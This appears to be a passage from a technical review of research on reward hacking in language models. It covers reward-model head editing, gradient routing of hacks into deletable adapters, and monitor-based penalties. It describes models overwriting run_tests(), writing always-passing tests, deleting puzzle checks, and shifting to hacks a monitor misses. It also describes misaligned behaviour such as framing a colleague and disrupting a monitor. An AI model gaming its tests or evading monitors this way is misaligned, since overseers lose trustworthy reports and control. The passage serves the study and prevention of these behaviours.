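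Every model learned to hack in the prompted setting, for most strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. After training on the documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack. Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in four tests for some of the runs in which the model learned to hack. A judge model counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or strategic deception.

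| Model and source of the hacks | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
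| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

The rates for framing a colleague range from 4 to 65 per cent, and even two seeds of the same Olmo model differ by 26 points. The team publishes a combined score of 12.8 per cent for the first row, but the average of its four rates is 19.3 per cent. The published score equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because the team dropped two of the original six tests but kept the divisor.

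Not all of this misalignment came from hacking. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, training on the documents raised the combined score before any reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-weight Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run with the loopholes closed, so its rise is less certain than it looks from the 65 per cent figure. In further runs that mistakenly combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

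A model can therefore hack regularly without becoming broadly misaligned. This is evidence against the simplest shared-cause explanation, that whatever produces the hack also produces the broader misalignment. A weaker version is still possible, in which hacking strengthens a general tendency in some models but not others.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that which outcome occurs may depend on the number and variety of loopholes in training. A model can memorise each exploit separately when there are only three, but when there are many different ones, it may be simpler to learn a general habit of seeking reward. They think such a habit is more likely to affect the model's character as a whole. If they are right, whether hacks share a location depends on the training, and a fix developed on a model trained with one loophole may not work on a model trained with hundreds.

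They have one observation that could fit this. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, Olmo 32B learned to hack while its written reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem, and it became less misaligned than the same model trained without the penalty. The team guesses that a model that hacks without reasoning about it has memorised the exploit. But the comparison comes from a few runs, and a model that hides its reasoning about hacking may also hide its misalignment from the tests.

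The replication measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether hacking and misalignment have one internal cause. There is some evidence for the misalignment half of that idea. According to Wilhelm and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that emergent misalignment corresponds to a simple linear structure in the activations that recurs across fine-tuning runs. That structure still has to be connected to hacking, and the AISI team has released some of its trained models. A researcher could compute a hacking direction in the 7-billion-weight Olmo model from its coding answers, remove it, and measure both the hack rate and how often the model frames a colleague. She could then repeat the test with a misalignment direction. If the two behaviours have one cause, removing either direction should reduce both, and by more than removing an unrelated direction that accounts for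 the same share of the variance.

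## Removing hackable directions from a reward model

The experiments so far looked for reward hacking inside the model that hacks, but a hack can also originate in the model that computes the reward. No program can check whether an answer is helpful or well written, so developers train a second language model, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and output a single score. It learns from pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one. If the preferred answers were often longer, the reward model may learn to overrate length, and a model trained on its scores can then get higher scores by padding its answers.

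Editing the reward model fixes a specific part of that model, but the fix affects the policy (the model being trained) as a whole. Such an edit can't stop a policy from overwriting its unit tests, because the score comes from running the tests, not from a reward model.

### One vector at the end

Where an ordinary language model ends by computing probabilities for the next token, a reward model usually has a much simpler last step, the reward head. It takes the final activation $h$ at the last token and computes

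$$r = w\cdot h,$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. (Some models add a constant, which makes no difference when comparing two answers.) Moving $h$ by one unit along a direction $v$ changes the score by exactly $w\cdot v$.

Suppose that activations have only two entries, that $w = (3, 1)$, and that hacked answers lie further along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ than honest ones. Then $w\cdot v = 2.6$, so each unit of the hack earns 2.6 points. Full removal subtracts the part of $w$ that lies along $v$:

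$$w' = w - (w\cdot v)\,v = (3,1) - 2.6\,(0.6,0.8) = (1.44,\,-1.08).$$

Now $w'\cdot v = 0$, so moving along $v$ no longer changes the score. With the old weights, an honest answer at $(2, 1)$ scores 7 and a hacked one at $(2.4, 3.2)$ scores 10.4. With the new weights, they score 1.8 and 0.

The edit also changes how the model scores other things. The weight on the second entry went from 1 to −1.08. If citing relevant cases in a legal answer also raises that entry and no other, the edited model penalises those citations.

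### HARVE and its benchmark

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of edit to eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights. To test them, the team built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one. The hacks follow 13 patterns. Eight are flaws in legal answers, such as invented sources, omitted parts of a legal test, or removed hedges like "likely". The other five are general and include answering a different question and hiding an error in polished prose.

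For the 784 legal pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers with help from a language model. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The 419 general pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test. The benchmark measures whether a reward model would reward these hacks. It doesn't measure whether a policy would learn them, since no policy discovered them in training.

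Before any editing, the eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of test pairs. Results varied with the type of flaw in the bad answer. Six of the models scored the good answer higher in every pair where the bad one reversed the burden of proof, but GRM-Llama-3.2 did so in only 21.4 per cent of the pairs with missing hedges.

For each reward model, the team picked the three or four legal patterns on which the model did worst in the training pairs. For each pattern $k$, they kept only the pairs in which the model scored the hacked answer higher. The pattern's direction $v_k$ is the difference of means over those pairs, scaled to length 1.

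They then edited the reward head:

$$w' = w - \alpha P w.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the chosen directions, so with one direction and $\alpha = 1$ the edit is the same as in the worked example. The team chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and always picked a value above 1, which penalizes the hack as well as removing the reward for it. In the example, each unit of the hack would lower the score by 0.65 points at $\alpha = 1.25$ and by 3.9 points at $\alpha = 2.5$.

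The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer, before and after the edit. The averages are calculated from the eight rows.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
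| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |
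| Average | | 62.3 → 86.2 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 61.7 |

The gain on targeted patterns is large in every model and was measured on pairs that weren't used to compute the directions. It averages 24.0 points, although the paper's text gives 21.1. The text also reports that the other patterns improved in all eight models, but three got slightly worse on them. The better of two fine-tuned baselines averaged 69.6 per cent on targeted patterns and 82.1 on the others. The fine-tuning used fewer than a thousand pairs and a small adapter, so heavier training might have closed the gap.

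On the hard set of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the worse answer has the more attractive style. Much of the average gain there comes from RM-Mistral, and without that model the gain is 3.1 points. The team also looked at RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so the result isn't fully independent.

Neither benchmark detects overcorrection well. In RewardHackBench's legal pairs, the suspicious feature is always in the worse answer, so a reward model that penalised every confident statement would do well on the pairs with missing hedges. This may be why values of $\alpha$ above 1 looked best. RM-Bench has an easy set, where the better answer is the more polished one, but the team reports results only for the hard set.

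### Whether the patterns share directions

Liu, Bo and colleagues don't report the cosines between the directions for different patterns. They compare each one with a style direction, computed from the longest and shortest good answers, and find an average cosine of 0.40. If two pattern directions each had that cosine with the style direction and shared nothing else, their cosine with each other would be only 0.16.

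In some models the overlap must be larger. In the smaller InternLM2, the direction for missing legal elements has a cosine of 0.79 with style, and the direction for reasoning that favours the user's preferred outcome has 0.84. Two vectors with cosines $a$ and $b$ to a third have a cosine of at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

with each other, which here is 0.33. In the 20-billion-weight InternLM2, the cosines with style are between 0.12 and 0.24, too low to show any overlap.

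The edits also helped with some patterns they didn't target. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on answers to the wrong question rose by 5.7 points, mostly because of large gains in three models. Accuracy on polished but flawed answers fell by 1.1 points. The patterns seem to have something in common in some models, but editing for a few legal hacks is not a general fix.

Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average, while removing the rest of each pattern direction raised it by 5.3. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, far more than the two changes combined. The team concludes that hacking arises from directions that interact, but accuracy can show this gap without any interaction. The score is linear, so the two partial removals reduce the response to a pattern by amounts that add up exactly to the full reduction. Accuracy,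 however, only counts which answer scores higher. If a hacked answer's score leads by 3 and each partial removal cuts that lead by 2, neither removal alone changes the winner, but both together do.

In every fooled pair, $w\cdot(h^{\text{hacked}} - h^{\text{good}})$ is positive by definition, so the cosine between $w$ and $v_k$ must be positive too. This weakens the team's evidence that fooled pairs isolate what the model rewards, because that evidence is the higher cosine. They also had only nine fooled pairs per direction on average, and sometimes three. A useful control would compute directions from pairs that the model misjudges but that contain no particular hack. If removing those directions worked equally well, the edit would be correcting general errors rather than specific hacks.

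### Biases that yield and biases that resist

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, an ICML paper, tested five reward models and sorted their biases by whether removing a direction corrected them. They removed the direction from the final activation instead of from the weights. With a linear reward head this is the same edit, because

$$w\cdot\big(h-(v\cdot h)v\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot v)v\big)\cdot h.$$

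They used $\alpha = 1$ in every experiment except one on confidence. They computed the directions from pairs of contrasting answers, without filtering for pairs that fooled the model.

They classed three biases as simple:

- **Length.** An older model preferred verbose correct answers to mathematics questions. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. Removing one direction narrowed the gap in both cases.
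- **Uncertainty.** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. The edit reduced this penalty in all five. Afterwards, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they judged correctly.
- **Position.** The models favoured answers in certain places in a list, and the edit clearly reduced this in three of the five.

Removing all three kinds of direction together lowered accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The team counted a loss of up to 5 points as acceptable, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The team computed a new length direction for open-ended prompts, so the one from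 mathematics may not transfer well.

In the confidence experiment, the team measured the correlation between each model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the directions carried real information about which answers were right. These results are a reason for caution about the removal strengths that HARVE used, although the two teams removed different directions.

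Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy with questions that each model could answer correctly, adding the user's own suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred agreeing with it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The edit couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

HARVE, by contrast, raised accuracy on the sycophantic patterns in RewardHackBench for every model. The results are compatible because the benchmark contains no pairs in which agreeing with the user is the better answer, so a reward model that penalised all agreement would appear to have no sycophancy problem.

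The other bias they classed as resistant is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. There is less evidence that this bias resists editing, because in the main experiments they tried to remove agreement with the user but not the style preference.

### Where the reward model computes the bias

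An edit to $w$ works as long as the bias affects the final activation along $v$, so a successful edit doesn't show where in the network the bias arises.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced a formatting bias by suppressing features in the early layers of reward models built on Llama 3.1. They looked for features that respond to Markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bold text, and found most of the 100 strongest candidates in layers 1 to 3. Suppressing the top ten raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard set by an average of 7.3 points across six models. However, they searched only layers 0 to 9, because their sparse autoencoders came from the original Llama model and reconstructed activations in later layers poorly.

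*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) takes individual neurons that correlate strongly with five superficial features and sets them to their median values. It reports gains on reward benchmarks and in the policies trained afterwards. The interventions in this section differ in location and size, but all reduce bias.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of finding the important components in two 32-layer reward models. The first measures how much each component adds directly to the score. By this measure, the last MLP block was among the top ten components in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every category tested. The second is activation patching between the preferred and rejected answers. For helpfulness in the Skywork model, patching the first MLP block had the largest effect, and patching the late blocks had almost none. The correlation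 between the two rankings averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the other model.

Nadaf patched only one pair per category. The early effects may also be mostly disruption, because the two answers are different texts. Swapping the first MLP block changed Skywork's score by 30.3 points, nearly five times the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. The experiment shows that a component's direct contribution poorly predicts its causal effect, but it doesn't establish that the preference forms in the first layer.

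*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes finding the parts of a reward model that make it hackable before a policy can exploit them. Liu suggests that reward models develop separate circuits, or groups of components, for rare inputs. These circuits would get little training, so their scores would be unreliable, and a policy could drift towards answers that they overrate. The method would find neurons that are more active on rare inputs, check them with activation patching, and train the reward model on more examples that activate them. This is a position paper with no experiments, so there is no direct evidence yet for either the circuits or the remedy.

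### What happens to the policy

The HARVE team didn't train a policy on an edited reward model. A later paper by the same lead author did. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, learn a measure $z$ of each superficial attribute, such as length or confidence, and compute how the final activations vary with it:

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z).$$

Since $\mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot h, z) = w\cdot C$, removing the part of $w$ along $C$ leaves the score uncorrelated with the attribute on the data used to compute $C$. On three benchmarks, this improved accuracy by 6.0 to 15.7 points on average. Removing the autoencoder's direction for the attribute improved it by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, so a direction that represents an attribute isn't necessarily the right one to remove.

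For each new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores to choose which attributes to correct, without knowing which answers people preferred. On one benchmark, correcting only sycophancy gained 5.0 points on average, while correcting one attribute chosen for each reward model and dataset gained 15.7.

They then trained two policies with GRPO, using RM-Mistral with and without a combination of these edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

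| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies trained with the edited reward model were less verbose and sycophantic than those trained with the original, at similar or better quality. Qwen still became slightly wordier than it had been before training. The paper reports no results from repeated runs, and the experiment used only one reward model, on which the edits had worked unusually well. Still, the results are direct evidence that editing the reward head can change what a policy learns.

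Editing the reward model doesn't change a policy that has already finished training, because the hacking habit is in the policy's own weights. Further training on the edited reward may not remove the habit either. With full removal, two answers that differ only along $v$ get the same score, so GRPO doesn't favour the one without the hack. GRPO discourages the hack only if $\alpha$ is above 1 or if the hack lowers the answer's quality in a way that the reward model detects. When Beigi and colleagues gave a hacking model complete tests, the hacks failed, so there was a clear penalty to learn from.

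OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from production. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal favoured answers with those words. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and many of its training examples included goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

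## Training the hack into a removable part of the model

If hacking has no natural location in a policy, training might give it one. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this in four steps:

1. Add new neurons or an adapter to the model. This is the removable part.
2. Label some of the training examples that show the unwanted behaviour.
3. Train with the whole model switched on, but let the labelled examples change only the removable part. The other examples can change both parts.
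4. Delete the removable part before anyone uses the model.

Let $\theta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\theta_{\text{drop}}$ be the two sets of weights, $L_i$ the training loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $m_i$ be 1 for labelled examples and 0 for the rest. In its simplest form, one training step makes the changes

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{keep}} = -\eta\sum_i (1-m_i)\,\nabla_{\text{keep}}L_i, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{drop}} = -\eta\sum_i \nabla_{\text{drop}}L_i.$$

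Filtering would leave the labelled examples out of both sums. With routing, a rollout that overwrites `run_tests()` still receives its reward and makes the hack more likely, but only by changing weights that the developer will delete.

### Absorption

Routing would be no better than filtering if the unlabelled hacks taught the kept part the same hack. Cloud and colleagues propose that an effect they call absorption often prevents this. The labelled examples create features in the removable part that also respond to similar unlabelled examples. These features improve the model's predictions on the unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the kept part to learn.

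Researchers trained a 303-million-weight language model so that, in layers 6 to 18, predicting the word "California" could update only the weights that write to one entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not applied this restriction to those words.

In another experiment, they tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees from a small model. Whenever some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did. A competing method ran labelled stories through one module and all other stories through another, and it failed unless every forest or tree story was labelled. This fits the proposed explanation, because a module that is switched off for the unlabelled stories can't absorb anything from them. Routing also made the model worse at other stories,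 more so as more data was routed.

### A grid world with part-time supervision

Cloud and colleagues also tested the method on reinforcement learning, with a very small network that moves around a five-by-five grid. It is supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the reward distinguishes the two only in supervised episodes. In the other episodes, reaching either one earns +1. The network's input shows whether a square is under supervision, so ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts when supervised and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

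For gradient routing, the network had a diamond module and a ghost module. Supervised episodes updated only the matching module, and unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. With 5 per cent supervision, the diamond module alone did about as well as the other methods with six times as much supervision.

Researchers who later reran the experiment tried a simpler method, early stopping. Under ordinary training, the network performed well at first and got worse only when it began to exploit the unsupervised episodes. The researchers held back some of the supervised episodes and used them to choose the best checkpoint. This roughly matched gradient routing at most levels of supervision, but did slightly worse at 1 per cent supervision, where they had picked the stopping rule by hand. Early stopping needs held-back episodes that represent how people will use the model, and the model misses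 whatever it would have learned later. Still, the grid-world experiment doesn't show that a developer needs a removable part.

### Missing labels

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied how many labels can be missing with the method still working. They trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. They also changed the method to block updates to the kept weights directly. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the learning of other weights.

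The model learned a good deal of Spanish as soon as a few Spanish stories got past the filter. With routing, its knowledge of Spanish grew more slowly as the share of unlabelled stories increased. The gradients from unlabelled Spanish stories were mostly larger in the removable part, which is the most direct evidence for absorption. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less Spanish into the kept part. Routing left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. On a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, where the target was biology, routing needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

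Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since used the approach to put dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users. But knowledge of Spanish or biology comes from a fixed set of texts, while in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples. If a monitor misses one kind of hack, training can therefore make that kind more common. In the Spanish experiment, labels were also missing at random, whereas a real monitor tends to keep missing the same kinds of hack.

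### Routing hacks that a monitor catches

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests routing against such a monitor. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to the MLP block of every layer, one to keep and one to remove. In Qwen3-8B, the adapters of each kind total 28.3 million weights, or about 0.35 per cent of the model. The hack therefore goes into a small set of weights spread across all 36 layers.

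The model played Countdown, a number puzzle in which it might have to reach 98 using 44, 19 and 35 once each. It returned its solution with a test file, and earned the full reward if the solution passed the test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by deleting the check that each number appeared once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor caught every always-passing test but no other hack. The team first trained the model on examples that included hacks, so it hacked in 4.7 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning began.

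Penalising the attempts that the monitor flagged ended the always-passing tests, but the model learned to delete the number check in about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking at all. With GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. Deleting the adapter reduced hacking of every kind to 1.6 per cent, with a standard error of 0.4 over eight runs. The model then solved 79.2 per cent of puzzles in a version without loopholes, compared with 60.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. (The paper's text puts the gain at roughly 16 points, although these figures give 19.)

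The routing helped reduce hacking. When the team let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the model solved about as many puzzles as with routing but hacked in roughly 22 per cent of attempts.

Labelled routing nearly eliminated hacking in these experiments without visibly reducing ability. However, the team chose environments and monitors for which a penalty fails, and doesn't estimate how often penalties fail in practice. In a variant where only half the puzzles could be hacked, inoculation prompting worked equally well. This method asks for the hack in the training prompt and removes the request after training, so it needs neither adapters nor a monitor during training.

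### Why the undetected hacks stayed away

Absorption can't explain the Countdown result, because the hacks that the monitor missed never became common, even with both adapters switched on. The model had already found a hack that earned the full reward, so it had little to gain from another. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 12 detected hacks, one undetected hack and three failures. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average it subtracts but keeps them in the standard deviation, so the undetected hack has an advantage of

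$$\frac{1-0.25}{\sqrt{\frac{13}{16}\times\frac{3}{16}}} \approx 1.92,$$

about half the 3.87 it would have as the only success among 16 unflagged attempts.

Ward and colleagues describe another effect, inoculation, which would apply even when undetected hacks do occur. Say that the model hacks with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(k+d)})$, where $k$ is the contribution of the kept part and $d$ that of the removable part. An unlabelled hack pushes $k$ up in proportion to

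$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial k} = 1-p.$$

When $p$ is 0.05, the push is 0.95. If labelled hacks raise $d$ enough to bring $p$ to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, and the kept part learns one nineteenth as much from each unlabelled hack. This differs from absorption, in which the removable part takes a larger *share* of each update.

They also trained a model with 135 million weights in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor misses only "indeed". When the team penalised or filtered out the flagged answers, the models learned to use the undetected hacks almost exclusively. GRAFT suppressed both detected and undetected hacks, even in environments where the models kept using undetected hacks during training. But the team found little sign of absorption in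 the gradients, so inoculation may account for much of the effect.

The method works only if the undetected hacks resemble the detected ones and there are enough detected ones to learn from. In an addition task with the same bonus words, swapping which words the monitor caught left the deployed model hacking about 60 per cent of the time.

To test how general the removable adapter's learning was, the team ran the Countdown model on LeetCode problems with editable tests. With both adapters on, it hacked in 39.6 per cent of attempts, against 11.5 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning. Most of these hacks copied the expected answer from the visible test into the solution, a trick that Countdown doesn't allow. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9 per cent, so the adapter had evidently learned something broader than one exploit. But in four of five variants with prompts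 less like those in training, the hacking rate stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's, and deleting the adapter lowered coding ability by 3 to 7 points.

In its largest experiment, the team trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half the attempts were hacks, and a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When the prompt explicitly asked for cheating, the GRAFT model never cheated on 99 new tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent and solved about as many tasks honestly. Without the request, most methods produced hack rates below 5 per cent, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

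### What routing needs that filtering doesn't

Filtering only requires the developer to discard examples labelled as hacks. Routing uses the same labels, but the developer must also add the removable part before training begins, so it cannot repair a model that already hacks. The training code must also keep the gradients of flagged and unflagged examples separate. Ward and colleagues also had to modify the Adam optimiser, which would otherwise have cancelled much of the difference in scale between the two adapters' updates.

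The kept adapter also has to work alone, but training normally uses both adapters, so useful skills can end up in the one the developer deletes. GRAFT therefore includes some training with only the kept adapter switched on, in a separate environment that ideally has no loopholes. For Countdown, this training used ordinary LeetCode problems, and leaving it out made no significant difference. For the toy environments, it took place in the same environment with a penalty on flagged answers, so the kept adapter had some exposure to the monitor. Leaving it out there reduced performance on the real task to almost nothing in two cases and to below the starting model's in a third.

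Even with this practice, GRAFT often did worse than a reward penalty on the toy tasks. Routing lets the model keep hacking during training, and a model that hacks in every attempt produces no honest solutions to reinforce. This happened in a number-sorting task where the model couldn't tell which prompts allowed the hack. Letting a model hack is harmless in a number puzzle but could be dangerous if the model can reach outside systems.

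### Vampires, werewolves and missing labels

Routing would be more useful if it didn't need labels, because nobody can label a hack they don't know about. In July 2026, a researcher tried to replace the labels with a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B, computed as the average difference between the cheating and clean solutions in about 20 pairs. Rollouts that lay far enough along this direction would update only a removable LoRA adapter. The model trained in a smaller version of the LeetCode environment in which models can overwrite `run_tests()`.

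To save time, the researcher inserted four ready-made hacks into each batch of about 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps. Without routing, the hack rate reached 32.3 per cent. Routing with the hacking direction brought it to zero, but so did routing with a direction separating texts about vampires from texts about werewolves. With a random direction, the rate was 9.4 per cent. The inserted hacks came from another source, while the model wrote every honest attempt itself, so a direction only had to separate the inserted text from the model's own. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so if these figures come from single evaluations, the random direction left three hacks and the other two left none, a difference that could easily be chance.

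The researcher then removed the inserted hacks and tested how well various directions picked out hacks that the model had written itself. The score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, as F1 does, but gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

In theory, precision matters more than recall when flagging hacks. The removable part should absorb the hacks that go unflagged, but wrongly flagging an honest answer sends useful learning into the part that will be deleted. The researcher points out that nobody has tested this theory.

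| Where the direction was computed | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires and werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No direction computed without labels scored above 0.45. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean more than half the flagged answers were not hacks. In the gradients, the vampire direction scored higher than the one from hand-written hacks. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction scored far higher in a similar environment, but apparently on rollouts pooled from whole training runs. The Qwen3-4B test used a checkpoint from the start of hacking, which is when a router would have to begin working.

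The researcher then dropped the router and started two adapters from opposite ends of the hacking direction, hoping that hacks would collect in one and honest solutions in the other. Every rollout could update both. After 30 steps, with both adapters active, the model hacked in 52.9 per cent of attempts. Resetting the hack-side adapter to its starting values cut this to 19.5 per cent. After the reset, the model solved 17.2 per cent of the problems.

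With the signs reversed, the deployed model hacked in 22 per cent of attempts and solved 15 per cent. If the starting direction had determined where the hack went, this version should have kept most of its hacking. The evaluation again used 32 prompts, but rates of 19.5 and 17.2 per cent can't come from 32 single answers. They would fit 25 and 22 out of 128. Even with 128 independent answers per condition, the 2.5-point difference in the hack rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, so there is no good evidence that the direction mattered.

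Deleting half of what the model had learned may explain most of the drop. The experiment had no comparison in which both adapters started at random and the researcher deleted one, but Ward and colleagues ran something close to it. Their version without routing still hacked in 22 per cent of attempts after they deleted an adapter, while the model with no intervention hacked in most attempts. (It also had a lower learning rate and some loophole-free practice, so deletion may not account for the whole difference.)

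The type of adapter may have worked against the experiment as well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix both add to it, giving $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. If each could be any matrix at all, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

for every example, and nothing would make them specialise. Low-rank adapters have this problem to a lesser degree. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA kept behaviours apart less well than their MLP adapters, which have separate neurons.

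Some of the hacking may also have been in the base weights, where deleting an adapter can't remove it. *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, a starting checkpoint published for these experiments, comes from ten steps into training, when 6.6 per cent of the training rollouts were already hacks. The researcher had merged everything learned by then into the base weights.

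## Internal fixes compared with ordinary ones

Finding where a hack sits takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if the resulting fix works better than one that ignores the location. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built the LeetCode environment with overwritable tests to compare fixes on the same model and the same hack. They published their first results in the forum post *Steering RL Training* in December 2025.

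### Penalties and screening on LeetCode

The model, Qwen3-4B, was told in its prompt only that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. Before training, it overwrote the tests or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it hacked in about 79 per cent of its answers to new problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem and overwrote the tests anyway.

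The team compared two ways of treating a rollout that a monitor flagged as a hack. A penalty subtracted 3 points, the amount an answer earned by passing the tests. Screening dropped the rollout from the update. The flags came from the true labels, a probe on the model's activations, or Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The team trained each combination three times, with different seeds.

With true labels, the penalty reduced the hack rate to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Screening did not discourage unsuccessful attempts to overwrite the tests. Both treatments also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole, a result the team did not expect and has no firm explanation for.

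The probe, a logistic regression at layer 34 of 36, classified about 80 per cent of rollouts correctly during training. Using it as a penalty kept the hack rate at zero in all three runs, but when it was used for screening, one run learned to hack. The judge caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks, but its overall accuracy was only about 50 per cent, so it must also have flagged many honest answers. Using the judge as a penalty still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, two of the three runs learned to hack. In both uses, the judge produced models that were clearly worse at coding than those trained with the probe or the true labels.

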